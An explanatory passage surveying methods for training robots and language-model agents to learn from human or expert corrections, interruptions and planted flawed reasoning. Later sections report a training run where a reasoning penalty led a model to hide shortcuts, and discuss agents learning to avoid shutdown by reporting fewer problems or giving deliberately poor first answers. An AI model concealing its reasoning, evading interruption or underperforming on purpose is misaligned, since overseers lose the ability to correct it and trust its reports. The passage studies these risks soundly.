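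Human-gated DAgger keeps the person's actions that got the system out of trouble but discards the learner's actions that led to it. Recap, a later method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses both. The company says that demonstrations alone can easily bring a robot to a 50% success rate but are very hard to use to achieve reliable success. Recap adds human corrections and unassisted practice. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Recap trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

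1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with a person ready to take over by remote control. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A critic learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. The system compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction. If the result beats the prediction by a set margin, the action receives the label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always receive the positive label.
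4. The policy trains on everything, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works, the system supplies the positive label.

The model can thus learn from poor actions without adopting them. Amin and colleagues compared the model trained with Recap to the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations of each task. On espresso making and varied laundry, Recap more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For box assembly, each of two training rounds used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human interventions. Successes per hour fell after the first round but reached about twice the starting level after the second.

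It's unclear how much the human corrections contributed, because the box experiment had no version without them. Robots folding T-shirts and shorts improved their rate by 50% over two rounds without corrections. In another test, a robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up after two rounds of 600 unassisted attempts, and succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues expect corrections to fix large mistakes but not finer points such as speed. A takeover disrupts the run, and even experts vary in how well they intervene.

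*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts Recap to humanoid robots in shops, keeps Recap's rule of giving every human correction a positive label. This rule assumes that the operator always acts well, so a clumsy correction would get the same label as a skilful one.

The number of interventions can also measure progress. Physical Intelligence reports that adding data from Weave, a partner that ships robots to customers, to a model's early training halved the interventions per load of laundry and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. The drop in missed grasps is useful support because the number of interventions also depends on how patient the operators are. In April 2026 the company announced a general model that it says matches specially trained ones on many tasks (Physical Intelligence's *π0.7*). If so, robots may need fewer separate rounds of correction for each new task.

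### Expert corrections for software agents

A language model acting as the expert can label states without controlling the run and without the problem of delayed responses. It can also take over at any turn. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a weaker student model begin a software repair, then switched to a stronger model at a random turn, up to the thirtieth. The stronger model received the history but was not told that another model had written it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug. The stronger model then found it, wrote a patch and tested it.

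Lauffer and colleagues kept a run only if the final code passed its tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part. Their larger student, with 32 billion parameters, initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Training it on another 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%, whereas training it instead on a mixture of 2,000 complete runs and 961 corrected ones raised it to 40.0%.

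Training on the student's turns as well left the model at 31.8%, almost where it had started, even though every run in the data had ended in success. Those turns contained the mistakes that the expert later repaired. Only 3.6% of the runs contained long loops of repeated actions, but leaving those runs in lowered the result from 40.0% to 36.4%. A passing test at the end therefore doesn't show that every step is worth imitating.

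Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, follow the original algorithm more closely. At each turn, they run either the student's or the teacher's action, chosen at random, and the probability of choosing the teacher's falls as training proceeds. The teacher labels every turn. The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that students of two sizes solved after training.

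| Training | What the student learns from | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Test results of its own runs | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Plain imitation | The teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's token probabilities on the student's own runs | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | The teacher's choice at every turn | 24.5% | 27.3% |
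| Student and teacher alternate at random | The teacher's choice at every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The best version beat distillation by a modest 17 or 18 tasks, but the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker because that method trained on only 293 tasks, while the others had 2,338 available. Unlike distillation, DAgger needs only the teacher's answers, so a developer can use a commercial model that doesn't provide its token probabilities.

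A teacher that reads a faulty history may be misled by it. If a stronger model took over the revenue run at step 4, it would find currency conversion recorded as the cause and might just search the conversion code more skilfully. Lauffer and colleagues' method would discard the run if the result failed its tests. Li and colleagues' training objective has no such filter, so the model being trained would learn a misled teacher's mistake.

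### Writing the recovery into the data

An expert who takes over may correct a mistake without explaining it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add the explanation in *STeCa*. Their agent, built on Llama-2-7B, first imitates expert runs of simulated household tasks and then explores on its own. After each action, the system generates five continuations and scores the action by the share that succeed. If an action scores lower than the expert action before it, the system treats it as a deviation. GPT-4o then writes a thought identifying the mistake and leading to the expert's action, which is followed by the rest of the expert's run.

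The agent trains on these repaired runs, on expert continuations from points where it had failed, and on its own successes. The weight of each example depends on d, the distance between two runs on a scale from 0 to 1. Repairs and expert continuations receive a weight of 1 + ηd, which favors large corrections, and the agent's own successes receive 1 − ηd, which discourages detours. In ALFWorld, one of the two environments, η was only 0.01, so the weights hardly differed. Training on the same kinds of data without the weights gave an average success rate of 69.6%, compared with 70.9% for the full method, so the data evidently mattered more than the weights.

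Plain imitation reached 63.3%. The best earlier method, IPR, trains on pairs of better and worse actions and reached 68.6%. The newer method's advantage over IPR was much larger when the agent had to continue from a history that already contained a deviation.

| Tasks | Lead over IPR, ordinary runs | Lead over IPR, after a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, familiar | 2.0 points | 10 points |
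| VirtualHome, new | 1.7 points | 9 points |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 4.0 points | 11 points |
| ALFWorld, new | 1.4 points | 9 points |

This is good evidence that the agent learned to recover, since a general improvement would have raised both columns about equally. The explanations had to come from a strong model. When the agent wrote its own, average success fell to about 68%, slightly below IPR.

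The method for finding deviations is crude. With five continuations per action, scores move in steps of 20 percentage points, and any drop counts as a deviation. If an action left the true chance of success unchanged at 50%, the score would still drop about 38% of the time by chance. Some of the "mistakes" in the training data were therefore probably harmless actions.

### Rewarding a better second answer

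SCoRe trains a model to correct itself without a teacher. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model answers a problem, receives a general instruction to look for errors, and answers again. The model trains only on its own pairs of attempts, and a program checks both answers.

Rewarding right answers alone tends to produce a model that gives its best answer first and then repeats it. SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written, so the model can earn more reward only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the change in correctness between them. The bonus is positive when a wrong answer becomes right and negative when a right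 one becomes wrong.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash originally scored 52.6% on its first answer and 41.4% on its second. After SCoRe, it scored 60.0% and 64.4%, so revision went from losing 11.2 points to gaining 4.4. Most of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. In terms of the rates used for interventions, the disruption rate d fell from 30% to about 2%, while the recovery rate r rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

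### Starting from flawed reasoning

A model can also practise recovering from errors that someone else plants. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this approach for safety in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. In their tests, safety means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They first showed that the opening of a model's reasoning strongly affects its response. A 32-billion-parameter model gave safe responses to 72.2% of harmful requests, but to only 35.1% when its reasoning had to start with 200 words from a less safe model.

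Their training method is also called RECAP, but it is unrelated to the robotics method. For a harmful request, another model writes the start of a reasoning trace that leans towards compliance. For a harmless request that looks suspicious, the planted opening leans towards refusal. The model being trained continues from there. Its reward depends on the final response, so it earns little by following the planted opening. The model is not trained to produce the planted words. The data also included 3,000 ordinary mathematics problems with no planted reasoning.

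An 8-billion-parameter model trained with flawed openings planted in its reasoning scored 98.7% for safety on harmful requests with such openings. A baseline trained on the same prompts with the same kind of reinforcement learning, but without flawed openings, scored 79.2%. On tests with nothing planted in the reasoning, safe responses to disguised harmful requests rose from 72.9% with the baseline to 88.8%, and helpful responses to harmless requests that looked suspicious rose from 78.0% to 91.9%.

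The openings had to be wrong. A model that started from safe reasoning could earn its reward by continuing it, and ended up less safe than the baseline. Using flawed openings for every harmful prompt gave worse results than using them for half, because the model got no practice in starting well.

It is uncertain whether the method would work for ordinary reasoning errors. Peng and colleagues planted no such errors in the mathematics problems, and they regard how to choose useful wrong solutions as an open question. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* reports that supervised training on artificial errors failed to teach models to correct themselves. Reasoning errors may also be harder to detect than harmful plans, which conflict with a general rule, because a wrong line of algebra may look like any other line.

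Learning to override planted reasoning could also make a model harder to correct. In one attack, Peng and colleagues repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning with an instruction to ignore the discussion so far and start again, then replanted the flawed opening. After three rounds, the trained model was still safe in 97.4% of cases, compared with 69.7% for the baseline. But a genuine correction may arrive in the same place and in similar words. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues found that models often doubted true updates inserted into their reasoning, and training only on false updates might strengthen that doubt. Peng and colleagues did not test whether their model still accepts true corrections.

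### Training for interruptions

*When Users Change Their Mind* tested web agents on tasks where the user changed the request partway through. Large models did best when the update came late, since they could reuse much of their work, but smaller models did worse the later it came. After a late update, an agent has to fix both its plan and what it has already done on the website, so training only on early updates would leave out the hardest cases.

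*Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) trains a reasoning model to work with interruptions, using reinforcement learning to adjust a small added module. The system pauses the model at linking words between thoughts, where a person or another model can give feedback that redirects or ends the reasoning. The trained model used shorter reasoning, with equal or better accuracy under a limited context. The main aim was efficiency, so this is weaker evidence about correcting a model that is confidently pursuing a wrong idea.

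The interruption test built by Wu, Miroyan and colleagues could supply harder training examples. A developer could reward only the right answer to the updated problem. Some of the interrupting messages should be false in ways the model can check. Otherwise the easiest way to earn the reward is to accept every message, and SWE-Touch showed how much damage wrong user edits can do.

### When a penalty hides the fault

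Most of these methods reward results or imitate good steps. A developer might also want to penalise bad reasoning anywhere in the trace, for instance with a process reward model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that did something similar by accident, applying its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

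A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the second may be easier to learn. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have thought that the training had removed most of the problem. Google cites the case to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same risk applies to mid-run correction. If the revenue agent loses reward whenever its notes contain a wrong diagnosis, it may learn to edit the code without writing down a diagnosis. The analyst would then lose the chance to object at step 3. A penalty for the faulty edit itself, based on a test of the code, doesn't give the agent this reason to leave the diagnosis out.

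### Avoiding or seeking interruption

A learner may also change its behaviour because of the interruptions themselves. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), using the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch them from outside. Suppose fetching earns a reward of 1 and sorting earns 0.6. Half the time that the robot goes out to fetch, it rains, and a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

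Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as temporarily replacing the learner's policy with a safe one. When the person wants to interrupt, the system follows the safe policy with probability θ and the learner's own policy otherwise. The learner counts as indifferent to interruption if, as θ approaches 1, it still converges on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

Whether a learner meets this condition depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning estimates the value of taking action a in state s by

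Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the learning rate and γ the weight on future rewards. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The update therefore uses the best next action, even if an interruption forces a different one, and the value of going outside stays the same. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows. Forced returns then count against going outside, and the learner becomes biased. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa also meets the condition if it draws the next action in its update from the learner's own policy.

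The learner must also keep experiencing what happens without interruption. If n is the number of visits to a state, one workable schedule shrinks both the chance of trying a random action and the chance that an interruption fails in proportion to 1/√n. Their product shrinks as 1/n, and because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the learner never stops exploring. This requires the stop button to fail sometimes during training. With a proportionality constant of 1, it would fail on one attempt in ten at the hundredth visit. Such failures are acceptable in a simulation but hardly on a factory floor.

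The proof for Q-learning covers problems with a limited number of states and describes behaviour only in the long run. Many methods for training language models instead reward a whole run according to its result, including any effect an interruption had on that result. An agent can then learn to avoid being stopped, perhaps by reporting fewer problems, if a stopped run counts as a failure. It can also learn to rely on rescue if a rescued run counts as a success. SCoRe's bonus could similarly teach a model to give a deliberately poor first answer, which leaves more room to improve. The model did not learn to do this, since its first answers became more accurate.

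Human takeovers in robotics could have this effect too. Recap can add a whole rescued attempt to its data, including the part before the person stepped in. If the attempt counts as a success, the critic may learn to rate the states just before the takeover too highly. Leaving out all interrupted runs would still make risky actions look safe, because people mostly interrupt runs that are going wrong. In a simulation, a developer can copy the state just before each interruption, let the copy continue without help, and use the result to score the learner's earlier actions.
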